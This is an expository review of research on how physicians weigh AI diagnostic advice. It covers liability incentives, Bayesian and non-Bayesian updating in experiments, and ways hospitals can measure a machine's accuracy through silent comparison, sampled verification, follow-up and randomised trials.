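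In one model, a physician chooses a treatment for a patient whose diagnosis is known. The standard plan suits most patients, but a nonstandard one, such as a much higher dose of a drug for ovarian cancer, is better for some. A physician who prescribes the standard plan is essentially safe from lawsuits, even if it harms the patient. One who prescribes the nonstandard plan may be liable for harm, but may also earn more. Without a machine, a well-chosen level of liability can offset the extra income and lead the physician to choose the best plan for the patient.

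She earns a fee for consulting the machine, which gives her an imperfect signal favouring one of the two plans. How the signal affects her liability depends on the legal rule. Under the prevailing rule, the standard of care still determines whether she is liable, and the machine's advice is only evidence for one side or the other. An emerging proposal would make the machine's advice the standard of care.

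| Machine advises | She prescribes | Liable for harm, prevailing rule | Liable for harm, emerging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes, more than without the machine | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes, less than without the machine | No |

Dai and Singh find that a physician may consult the machine when she is nearly certain and avoid it when she is less sure. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how this happens under the prevailing rule. A wrong plan is a loss of 1 to the physician because she cares about the patient. If the nonstandard plan harms the patient, liability adds a loss of 1 if she did not consult the machine, 1.5 if it advised against the plan and 0.5 if it supported the plan. The machine is right 80% of the time, and the fee for consulting it is 0.02. The probability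 that the nonstandard plan is wrong for this patient is e.

Suppose first that a physician intends to prescribe the nonstandard plan whatever the machine advises. If the plan is wrong, the machine will have advised against it 80% of the time, adding 0.5 to her liability, and supported it 20% of the time, subtracting 0.5. Consulting the machine therefore adds 0.3e to her expected liability, where e is the probability that the plan is wrong, and earns her a payment of 0.02. If e is below 6.7%, the payment makes consulting the machine worthwhile for her, even though she doesn't need its advice and will ignore it.

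She can also consult the machine and do what it advises. She is then wrong for 20% of patients, but her expected liability is only 0.1e, because she prescribes the nonstandard plan only with the machine's support. After the fee, following the machine costs her 0.18 + 0.1e, while prescribing the nonstandard plan without the machine costs 2e. Following the machine therefore costs less when e exceeds 9.5%. When e is between 6.7% and 9.5%, neither use of the machine is worthwhile, so she doesn't consult it.

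For the patient, a machine that is right 80% of the time improves on the physician's own choice only if e is between 20% and 80%. When e is 15%, her own judgement would be right for 85% of such patients and the machine's for 80%, but she follows the machine anyway because doing so protects her. Dai and Singh count this as overuse, along with consulting a machine only to ignore it.

In this calculation she never avoids the machine when it could have helped the patient, but that changes if the nonstandard plan brings her additional revenue worth, say, 1. Because the machine will sometimes advise the plan that pays her less, she prescribes the nonstandard plan without consulting the machine for every e between 6.7% and 29%. For patients in this range with e above 20%, the machine would have led to better treatment. Dai and Singh also find underuse when the nonstandard plan pays very little.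 The physician may then prescribe the standard plan without consulting the machine, so that no signal in favour of the alternative arises.

A more accurate machine doesn't solve the problem for every patient. If it is right 90% of the time, it will contradict her more reliably when she is wrong, and ignoring it adds 0.4e to her liability instead of 0.3e. In the lucrative case, she now consults it for the fee only if e is below 5% instead of 6.7%, so she stops using it for patients between those values. She also starts using it at 16% instead of 29%, so most of the patients who need the machine gain from the improvement. Dai and Singh conclude that policymakers should aim for appropriate use of AI, not simply more use.

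The emerging rule shifts the problem from one group of patients to another. Suppose the physician is liable for 1.5 whenever she harms a patient against the machine's advice and for nothing when she follows it, while the old rule still applies if she doesn't consult it. Without additional revenue, the gap between 6.7% and 9.5% closes, and she now consults the machine for patients who didn't need it. But when e is between 82% and 98%, and the standard plan is almost certainly right, she stops consulting it. Under the prevailing rule, she could collect the fee and prescribe the standard plan without risking liability. Under the emerging rule, the machine might advise the nonstandard plan, and she would then be liable if the standard plan harmed the patient. In their fuller comparison, Dai and Singh find that changing the rule can reduce both overuse and underuse for some patients and increase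 both for others, so neither rule is better overall.

An insurer can influence her more directly by paying for the machine only when she follows its advice. If she doesn't, the patient pays. According to Dai and Singh, this arrangement reduces overuse, and the insurer prefers it.

The physician in this model knows how accurate the machine is and makes a single decision. If she had to learn its accuracy from her own cases, liability would distort her evidence before anyone ordered a test, because she would see the machine's advice mainly for patients she chose to ask about. In the lucrative case, these would include patients she is nearly certain about and leave out many she is moderately unsure about. Even if she followed up every patient perfectly, she couldn't learn what the machine would have advised when she didn't ask.

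### What overruling reveals

A hospital can't tell which of these supervisors it employs by counting overruled recommendations. In the model of de Véricourt and Gurkan, a supervisor overrules a flag when her belief in the machine is too low to outweigh her own reading. In the model where attention takes effort, she knows the machine's value and overrules a flag because she has looked at the patient herself and found a reason to disagree. In the worked case, she overrules 142 of 500 flags and is right about 104 of them. She saves effort on the recommendations she follows, especially the all-clears, which she accepts without looking.

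Fear of blame also makes agreement hard to interpret. A supervisor who fears blame overrules the machine only when she is very sure, so her overrides are unusually accurate. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, about 10% of the flagged patients sent home by a supervisor without this fear have cancer. If she instead treats missing a cancer as twice as bad when the machine has flagged the patient, she sends home only about half as many flagged patients, and fewer than 6% of those have cancer. The low error rate shows that she should overrule the machine more often, but a hospital could mistake it for proof that physicians should do so less.

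The record of Dai and Singh's physician is the hardest to interpret. If she consults the machine to collect a fee and ignores its advice, her record contains overruled recommendations that could not have changed her mind. If she worries that the record could be used against her, she doesn't consult the machine at all, so the record contains no overruled recommendations.

To separate these explanations, a hospital would have to change one condition at a time and measure how often physicians overrule the machine. Giving physicians more time per case should change that rate if attention is the constraint. In the worked case, halving κ raises the share of flags that the supervisor overrules from 28% to 37% and improves her decisions. More time would not help a supervisor in the basic learning model, because her accuracy is fixed. Hiding the machine's recommendation from later reviewers, but not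 from the physician, should change the rate only if she fears blame or liability. If she then overrules the machine more often, her earlier deference was not a sign of confidence in it.

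## How do people weigh machine advice and learn from it in experiments?

Researchers can change one condition at a time more easily in an experiment than in a hospital, and several have done so with physicians and lay people who receive advice from a machine. Their results are relevant to two assumptions of the learning model. The first is that the supervisor uses Bayes' rule to combine her own reading with the machine's. The second is that she revises her belief about the machine's accuracy whenever a case shows whether it was right.

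### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, using an interface much like the one they use at work. For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Alongside the X-ray, the screen showed an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

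Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have required a very large and expensive sample. The experimenters therefore had each radiologist work under several conditions, in three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33, in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients four times, once under each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they wouldn't remember the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two designs show how the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes when the AI's prediction appears, which is the comparison needed to test Bayes' rule.

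Accuracy was hard to judge for the same reason as in the biopsy problem. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, physicians order it mainly for patients whom a radiologist already suspects of having the condition. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. This avoids verification bias, but it measures accuracy as agreement with the panel.

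By that standard, the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took 4% longer. Having the clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. Someone who correctly applied Bayes' rule would not, on average, do worse with more information, so these losses contradict the assumption that supervisors combine signals correctly.

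To find out what goes wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a model of how radiologists revise their log odds of disease:

log odds with the AI = d × (log odds from her own reading) + b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction).

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. Under Bayes' rule both weights are 1. The estimates were 0.88 for d and 0.26 for b, so the AI's prediction received about a quarter of the weight it would have under Bayes' rule. An earlier revision by Agarwal and colleagues used a different statistical method to estimate the likelihood ratio and reported weights of 0.87 and 0.26.

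The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had read. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist gives this patient a 50% chance of having it, and the AI gives 30%. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent, she raises her estimate above 50%, because 30% is higher than the usual 20%. But the AI probably detected the same shadow she did and gave it less weight, which may be a reason to lower her estimate. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while correct updating would have lowered them.

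A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough. Whenever she changes a decision, she changes it to the one that Bayes' rule prescribes, so the AI can't make her decisions worse. Neglecting the overlap between her reading and the AI's can move her in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this happens in 22.5% of assessments, and in those assessments the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' average error. A model that includes both errors reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions, while a model with underweighting alone does not.

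With the weights estimated for radiologists, the supervisor in the running example would in effect decide alone, whatever she learned about the machine. Suppose she knows that she has the better machine. If she suspects cancer and the machine gives the all-clear, the probability of disease is 10% under Bayes' rule but 36% under the radiologists' weights. If only the machine's signal is positive, the two figures are 36% and 13%. With an action threshold of 20%, the radiologists' weights would lead her to overrule the machine both times. She would give up her suspicion only if an all-clear were about 200 times as likely for a healthy patient as for a sick one, whereas under Bayes' rule anything above four times is enough.

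Real radiologists change their judgments more readily than this calculation suggests. The weights vary between radiologists, and 48% of them became more accurate with the AI. They also saw the AI's probabilities, which can be much stronger evidence than the yes-or-no signals in the running example.

People can give an AI little weight without reasoning incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it to a mistaken view of the AI. In the learning model, the second possibility would be a low belief in the machine. That explanation fits poorly with what the participants knew and said. Before they started, they saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example cases, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

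### Dividing the cases

A hospital could stop asking radiologists to combine the two readings if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to work out whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction should decide it. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. From the follow-up recommendations, they inferred that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed case, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability of disease is above 33%.

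For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost all cases if a missed case costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should decide more of them, up to about half. In most of those, they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists used Bayes' rule correctly, showing them the prediction would be the best arrangement for many more patients.

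The exact split is out of date, because the AI in the experiment was CheXpert, a 2019 academic system that uses only the X-ray. A more accurate system would be assigned more of the cases. But the reason for separating the two readers comes from the radiologists, so a better AI wouldn't by itself remove it. Separation also prevents radiologists from learning anything about the machine, because they never see its recommendations, and the calculation leaves out this drawback.

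### The same accuracy under two labels

Physicians might be equally cautious about any new evidence, whether or not it comes from a machine. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested this with 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each read six descriptions of patients with a suspected urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a test result. Some were told that the result came from a dipstick, a urine test they use routinely, and the others that it came from a hypothetical AI tool. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%, so Bayes' rule prescribes the same reaction to both.

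The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 41% less after an AI result. Much of this gap came from physicians who disregarded the AI. With the AI, 34% barely changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 7% with the dipstick. Those who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick.

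Physicians gave too little weight to the AI's negative results. With these accuracies, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third, so the negative result is the stronger evidence. Physicians with the dipstick allowed for this. Their weights were 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones, close to the weight of 1 under Bayes' rule. Physicians with the AI had read its sensitivity and specificity, but their weights were 0.87 and 0.55, which means that positive and negative results moved them equally far. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Danish physicians learn that a negative result on this dipstick helps to rule out an infection, and they have no such rule for a new AI.

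So physicians can come close to Bayes' rule, at least with a test they have used for years. The supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model interprets a new machine's advice as skilfully as these physicians interpret a dipstick result. Physicians may learn to do the same with an AI, but a 20-minute survey can't show whether they will.

The physicians who ignored the tool may still have been reasoning consistently with Bayes' rule. Many wrote that they didn't trust it or couldn't see how it worked, and someone who disbelieves the stated accuracy can reasonably disregard the result. The responses of those who used the tool but still underrated its negative results are harder to reconcile with the rule. None of the physicians mentioned liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark.

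These errors affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians were 38% less likely to withdraw an intended prescription if the result came from the AI. In the biopsy problem, a supervisor who underrated all-clears in this way would order more biopsies after them. Her patients would have more needless biopsies, but the results would give her better evidence about the machine.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether physicians allow for overlap between two results. In three further cases they showed both an AI result and a dipstick result, and told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. The dipstick gave these physicians no new information, but they changed their estimates as much as those who had two separate pieces of evidence. In comparable cases, seeing a redundant positive dipstick almost doubled the rate of prescribing. These Danish physicians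 made the same error as the radiologists, even though they were told about the overlap and the radiologists had to work out its extent for themselves.

### Advice of unknown reliability

Participants in both experiments received figures on the machine's accuracy, but people often receive only a recommendation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* examines this situation. Its 377 participants, all US residents, each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then received an AI's recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI was right on 76% of the images. The participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it.

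Participants changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted a firm opinion. When they had put the probability that a person was over 21 at 10% or less, the advice "over 21" raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32%. The same advice raised estimates just below 50% by about 8 points. Bayes' rule implies the opposite pattern. The AI labelled about 83% of people who were over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of those who were not. If its errors are independent of the participant's, this advice should raise an estimate of 2.5% to about 7%, and one of 45% to about 69%.

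Telling half of the participants the AI's accuracy made little difference. Two simple rules predicted the revised estimates better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule like the one fitted to the radiologists. In one of the simple rules, the recommendation sets a minimum estimate. For instance, "more likely over 21" means at least 50%. Someone whose estimate is below the minimum moves part of the way towards it, and someone already above it doesn't change their estimate.

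A supervisor who reacted like this would follow flags far too readily when a disease is rare. In the running example, she gives a patient a 6% chance of disease when she sees nothing herself. A flag from a machine as accurate as this AI should raise that to about 15%, still below her threshold of 20%, but the participants' typical jump would take her well above it. With the radiologists' weights, she would ignore even a machine that is 90% accurate. Expertise may explain the difference, and so may the form of the advice, since the radiologists saw a probability and the lay participants saw only a verdict. De Véricourt and Gurkan's supervisor is trained like the radiologists but receives only a verdict, like the lay participants, so it isn't obvious which result applies to her.

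### Evidence that leaves no trace

Combining a recommendation with one's own judgement is a different task from revising one's opinion of the machine after seeing the outcome. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined the second task by re-analysing an experiment in which 240 participants worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, ten rounds of each. In every round, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was correct, and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be correct in future.

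On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark (a slope of 0.49). This average is misleading because 67% of the time the reported belief did not change. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.95. Biswas and colleagues warn against taking the higher slope as proof that people are nearly Bayesian once they pay attention, since it excludes the rounds in which they did not react. Participants may also have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

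The more an outcome surprised participants, the more likely they were to change their report, so they did not overlook outcomes at random. For someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, the estimates of Biswas and colleagues imply that the odds of changing her report are about 2.2 times as high after a failure as after a success. Given how often reports changed overall, she would change her report after roughly 48% of failures and 29% of successes. If people did overlook outcomes at random, the learning model would need little correction. A supervisor who registered one biopsy result in three would need three times as many patients, but her belief would shift in the same way.

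If people whose reports don't change have failed to register the evidence, each error counts about 1.6 times as much as it should relative to a success. This looks the same as the extra weight on errors in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model of distrust, but it can arise without any dislike of machines. A factor of 1.6 would not make a supervisor permanently reject the better machine, but she would follow it for far fewer patients when the disease is rare.

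### What feedback does to reliance

All of Biswas and colleagues' participants received feedback, so their data can't show the effect of feedback. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) varied feedback in two experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI's predictions and could revise their own. About half learned after each revision what the couple had decided. Some participants also saw an explanation of how the AI reached its predictions.

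Reliance was measured by the weight of advice,

(initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI's prediction),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. Feedback raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had no reliable effect. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so they were right to rely on it more, although their own predictions improved only modestly.

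This supports the assumption that people revise their opinion of a machine when they see how its recommendations turn out. It also fits the insulin study better than the original experiments on algorithm aversion. But Ahn and colleagues measured whether reliance rose over ten couples, which does not show that people combine evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

Experiments on machine advice rarely give participants feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the outcomes, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. The typical participant had one session of about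 30 cases, with no practice. Another review that Berger and colleagues cite found feedback in 6 of 124 studies.

In studies with feedback, the human and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), while in studies without feedback they did slightly worse (by 0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap between them was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. Studies with explanations but no feedback had clearly worse results, possibly because people could not find out when to believe the explanations. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain all of these results.

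Most of these studies' findings about people and AI therefore come from conditions similar to a supervisor's first day with a machine. They provide little evidence about how a radiologist uses a machine's advice after seeing hundreds of biopsy results.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People form an opinion of a machine even when they don't learn the outcomes. In a 2021 study by Lu and Yin, 1,169 people predicted whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. They had little information about the model's accuracy. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) reports that how often the model agreed with them strongly influenced how much they relied on it.

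A supervisor can reasonably judge a machine by how often it agrees with her. In the running example, she agrees with the better machine on 74% of patients and with the worse one on 62%. Each agreement should therefore multiply her odds that she has the better machine by 1.19, and each disagreement by 0.68. If she had the better machine and used only this evidence, her belief that she had it would rise from 50% to 99% in about 140 patients, however rare the disease and without any biopsies. Lu and Yin's participants evidently used this kind of evidence, which the supervisor in the learning model ignores.

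The method fails if the supervisor and the machine make the same mistakes. Suppose the worse machine is right only about patients whom the supervisor also gets right. Out of 100 patients, they are both right about 70 and both wrong about 20, so they agree on 90. She would agree with this machine more often than with the better one, and would soon be convinced that it was the better one. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists and the AI shared errors because both read the same X-ray. Agreement is therefore a risky way to judge a machine in radiology, most of all for a physician who doesn't notice the overlap.

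In Lu and Yin's first experiment, the model's agreement with participants did not indicate its accuracy. According to figures from Henrique and Santos, the model was right in exactly 70% of trials whether agreement was high, medium or low. Participants' final answers were right in 63 to 64% of trials, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer.

Henrique and Santos used the same data to test an algorithm that decides, case by case, whose opinion to trust. The algorithm, a contextual bandit, learns from experience which choice works best in which circumstances. Its best version was right in about 95% of trials. The participants couldn't necessarily have done as well, because the algorithm found out whether each choice had worked and could learn from thousands of decisions by many people, whereas each participant had only a few cases and little feedback. Henrique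 and Santos acknowledge that their method depends on prompt and accurate feedback, so it would work poorly for patients a physician sends home, where feedback may be late or missing.

### Trust as a hidden state

Some researchers drop the Bayesian supervisor and try only to predict what people will do next. Henrique and Santos describe a 2023 model by Li, Lu and Yin that represents trust as a hidden Markov model. In such a model, a person is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly, such as "trusting" or "wary". Her state determines how likely she is to follow a recommendation, and she may switch states between cases. Researchers estimate both probabilities from people's behavior.

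A simple example with made-up numbers shows how a state of trust differs from a belief. Suppose a trusting supervisor has a 10% chance of becoming wary after each case, and a wary one has a 20% chance of becoming trusting again. In the long run, a supervisor is trusting two thirds of the time. Her only memory is her current state, so when she is trusting, she is as likely to turn wary after 500 good recommendations as after five. A Bayesian supervisor's belief, by contrast, contains everything she has learned from verified cases, so one error after 500 good recommendations would hardly change it.

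The person in this example also never stops changing her mind about whether the machine is good or bad and whether the disease is rare or common. In the model of de Véricourt and Gurkan, endless hesitation occurs only when the machine is better and the prevalence is low enough. A hospital that saw a physician go back and forth for years could not tell from this alone whether the cause was missing biopsy results or fluctuating trust.

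### When feedback comes only after acting

Supplying the missing outcomes would help both to detect distrust and to separate these two explanations. An experiment would need to compare people who learn every outcome with people who learn outcomes only after acting. Ahn and colleagues compared people who learned every outcome with people who learned none, and the participants in Biswas and colleagues' data learned every outcome. Neither design tests the prediction that feedback only after acting produces lasting hesitation.

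An experiment could test the mechanism behind it without following anyone for years. Suppose participants take the supervisor's role in the running example, know how accurate the two types of machine are, and start out 90% confident that theirs is the better type, which it is. At 20% prevalence, 30 cases with full feedback should raise their confidence to more than 99%. If they learn the outcome only when they order a biopsy, their confidence should fall to around 71%. Chance would hide this effect in any one person, but the average of a few hundred people would show it clearly. At 50% prevalence, confidence should rise with either kind of feedback.

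If partial feedback lowered confidence at 20% prevalence and raised it at 50%, that would be strong evidence for the model, because neither general distrust nor wandering trust predicts a fall only when the disease is rare. If confidence did not fall at 20%, a likely reason would be that participants also judged the machine by how often it agreed with them. Asking them to explain their ratings would help check this, as would repeating the experiment with a machine that shares their mistakes.

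## How can the machine's accuracy be established without relying on the supervisor's experience?

An experiment like that would show how people learn about a machine. A hospital that has already bought one wants to know whether the machine is better than its physicians. It can collect the missing evidence itself instead of waiting for the physicians to learn from their own biopsies, but the methods differ in the burden they place on patients and in what they leave unknown.

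### Recording the machine's advice without showing it

The hospital can hide the recommendations from the supervisor for a while. The supervisor decides alone while a computer stores the machine's advice, and somebody compares this advice with the biopsy results. Theorem 1 of de Véricourt and Gurkan guarantees that such a silent comparison eventually gives the right answer.

In the running example, at a prevalence of 20%, the drift with the better machine is +0.037 per patient. Suppose the hospital starts from even odds and wants odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, before it adopts the machine. The log odds must rise by log 19, or 2.94. At the average drift, this takes 2.94/0.037, or roughly 80 patients. The supervisor biopsies about 25 of them. With the worse machine, reaching odds of 19 to 1 against it takes about 60 patients.

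If the hospital stopped after exactly 80 patients, the record of a better machine would still support the wrong conclusion nearly one time in ten, through luck alone. It is safer to continue until the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. The chance of rejecting a better machine is then at most 1 in 19, however long the comparison lasts.

Meanwhile, the 80 patients, 16 of whom have cancer, go without the machine's help. The supervisor misses about 3 of the cancers and orders about 13 needless biopsies. The better machine would have halved both figures, but the hospital doesn't yet know that it has the better machine. If the better and worse machines are equally likely, the hospital should expect its machine to be right 80% of the time, as often as the supervisor, so hiding the advice does no expected harm at the start. The expected harm grows only as evidence for the machine accumulates.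 A hospital with good archives may avoid even this harm by running the machine on patients its physicians biopsied before the machine arrived, provided the developer did not train it on those cases.

A silent comparison can misestimate a machine's sensitivity because it covers only patients whom the supervisor suspects. Suppose she catches 160 of 200 cancers. Machine A catches 140 of those 160 and all 40 that she misses. Machine B catches all 160 and 20 of the other 40. Both have a sensitivity of 90%, but the estimates from biopsies would be 87.5% for A and 100% for B. The calculation of 80 patients assumes that her errors are independent of the machine's. If they aren't, the comparison can favour the machine that adds less to her own reading.

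### Checking some of the patients she sends home

The hospital could instead let the supervisor use the machine and verify a random sample of the patients she would otherwise send home. Suppose she follows the better machine at 20% prevalence, so that her log odds fall by 0.0427 per patient. The machine clears 74% of all patients, made up of 2% who have cancer and 72% who don't. If she checked every one of them, the missed cancers would subtract 0.02 × 1.099 = 0.022 from her log odds per patient, and the correct all-clears would add 0.72 × 0.251 = 0.181, for a net gain of 0.159. If she checks only a share c of them, her drift is

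−0.0427 + 0.159c,

which is positive only if c is above 0.0427/0.159, or about 27%.

For 1,000 patients, that means 200 biopsies on top of the 260 for flagged patients, and the extra 200 would find only about 5 cancers. Even then, she would only stop losing confidence in the machine. To learn as fast as in the silent comparison, she would have to check half of the patients it clears, which an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve.

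The required share is so high because the supervisor gives every result the same weight, even though she checks every flag but only some of the all-clears. If she checks one all-clear in 20, each cleared patient she checks stands for 20. Statisticians correct for this by inverse probability weighting, which divides each result by the probability that the patient entered the sample. The better machine clears 740 of every 1,000 patients. She would check 37 of them and expect to find 1 with cancer and 36 without. Multiplying these by 20 gives 20 missed cancers and 720 correct all-clears, which are the true numbers. With such weights, her average drift is +0.116 however small the share she checks.

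A sample this small, however, gives a noisy estimate of the machine's sensitivity. More than a third of the time, the 37 patients would include no cancers, and the sensitivity would seem to be 100%. If they included two, it would seem to be 82%. The hospital could not treat 37 biopsies as if they were 740, so it would have to pool the checks of several physicians or wait for several thousand patients.

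The hospital can learn more from each biopsy by sampling more heavily among the patients the supervisor suspects have cancer. She suspects it in 160 of the 740 patients the machine clears, and this group contains 16 of the 20 cancers the machine misses. Biopsying a random fifth of the group, or 32 patients, would find about three of them. The hospital could then sample a much smaller fraction of the other 580 patients. The weights still correct for the uneven sampling as long as every patient has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

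In theory, the supervisor could do without any checks. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in their appendix that she always learns the truth if she also draws the correct conclusions from unverified cases. In the running example, she and the better machine both find nothing in 58% of patients, while she and the worse machine both find nothing in 46%, so each such patient is slight evidence for the better machine, even without a biopsy. If she counts this evidence while following the better machine, her drift changes from −0.043 to +0.092. Giving the evidence about a third of its proper weight is enough to make the drift positive.

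But this calculation requires the supervisor to know the prevalence, her own accuracy and the accuracy of each type of machine, and it assumes that errors are independent. Random checks are worth the effort because they require none of this.

### Waiting for the outcome

A hospital can also check the machine's accuracy without biopsies by following the patients it sends home through later scans or a cancer registry, because many missed cancers grow until someone notices them. This takes time, but it spares healthy people a needless procedure and can cover everyone instead of a sample.

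*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses later outcomes to compare doctors with an algorithm. The data come from a free health service in China for couples planning a pregnancy. Doctors assess the risk of an abnormal birth, and the records also show how the pregnancy ended. The doctors typically don't know these outcomes when they see their next patients, so a researcher with the records can check the doctors' accuracy in a way the doctors can't.

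The algorithm was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Feng and colleagues compared it with each doctor separately and found, at a 95% level of credibility, that it outperformed 46.1% of them. When they replaced those doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's in a separate part of the data, the proportion of abnormal births detected rose by 46.6% and the false alarm rate fell by 10.1%. A machine can therefore be better than some supervisors but not others in the same health service.

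Feng and colleagues compare each doctor with the machine's whole receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, because a comparison with the average doctor would be misleading. The curve plots the share of cases caught against the rate of false alarms as the cut-off for raising an alarm changes. Suppose two doctors and a machine all have the same curve. One doctor is cautious, catching 95% of cases and raising false alarms for 50% of healthy patients. The other raises alarms less readily, catching 60% of cases with false alarms for 10%. On average, the doctors catch 77.5% of cases with false alarms for 30%. Because the curve bends, the machine might catch 85% at the same false-alarm rate. It would then look better than the doctors despite having no better information. Feng and colleagues also allow for chance, since the median doctor had only about 400 diagnoses.

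Unlike a biopsy result, a later outcome can change because of the machine's warning. A couple who hear that they are at risk may get treatment that prevents the abnormal birth, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Follow-up works best when the decision doesn't affect the outcome, or when the analysis accounts for that effect.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for cases where a decision determines which outcomes become known. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) propose a method for such cases that does not require checking the people whose outcomes are missing. The method randomizes whether the human sees the machine's recommendation in each case. The human always makes the final decision, so a court or hospital can run such a trial even where the law forbids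 a machine to decide.

Suppose a hospital hides the recommendation for 1,000 patients and shows it for another 1,000. Without it, the supervisor finds 160 cancers and orders 160 needless biopsies. With it, she finds 180 cancers and orders 80 needless biopsies. The hospital can't count the missed cancers in either group. But because it formed the groups at random, both should contain the same number of cancers, apart from chance:

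found without + missed without = found with + missed with.

If the supervisor finds 20 more cancers with the recommendation, she must miss 20 fewer. The hospital doesn't know whether missed cancers fell from 40 to 20 or from 140 to 120, but the difference is enough to decide whether to show the recommendation. If she also orders 80 fewer needless biopsies, and a missed cancer is as bad as four needless biopsies, the recommendation prevented harm equivalent to 20 × 4 + 80 = 160 needless biopsies.

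The result doesn't depend on how the supervisor reasons, whether her errors overlap with the machine's, or what she knows about a patient that the researchers don't. But the hospital would need about 5,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting 20 additional cancers per 1,000 patients by the usual statistical standard.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that showing the recommendation in one case doesn't affect decisions in other cases. A supervisor who learns from experience breaks this assumption, because each recommendation she sees can change how she treats the next one. The trial then measures how much the advice helps supervisors with the amount of experience they have during the trial. The result also depends on how they use the advice. If they all overruled a perfect machine, the trial would show no effect, and the hospital could wrongly conclude that the machine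 was useless.

How well the machine would do alone is harder to establish, because in neither group does the machine decide. Consider the 1,000 patients whose recommendations the hospital hid, and suppose it has the better machine. The supervisor biopsies 160 patients whom the machine would have cleared, and finds cancer in 16. On these patients the machine would have missed 16 cancers and avoided 144 needless biopsies, which is a net gain of 144 − 64 = 80. The machine also flags 100 patients whom she sends home, and nobody knows how many of them have cancer. If the number is k, acting on these flags brings a gain of 4k − (100 − k), and the machine's total advantage is

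80 + 4k − (100 − k) = 5k − 20.

Since k can be anything from 0 to 100, the advantage lies between −20 and +480. The true value is 160, because 36 of the 100 patients have cancer. The records alone can't quite rule out that the machine is worse, but it is better if at least five of these patients have cancer. Checking ten of them at random would probably be enough to show whether it is better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the narrowest such range that the data allow. They combine the two groups because a supervisor who sees a recommendation may act on it and so reveal an outcome that would otherwise be missing. They also suggest handing decisions to the machine only for the kinds of cases in which it would do better even if every unknown outcome counted against it.

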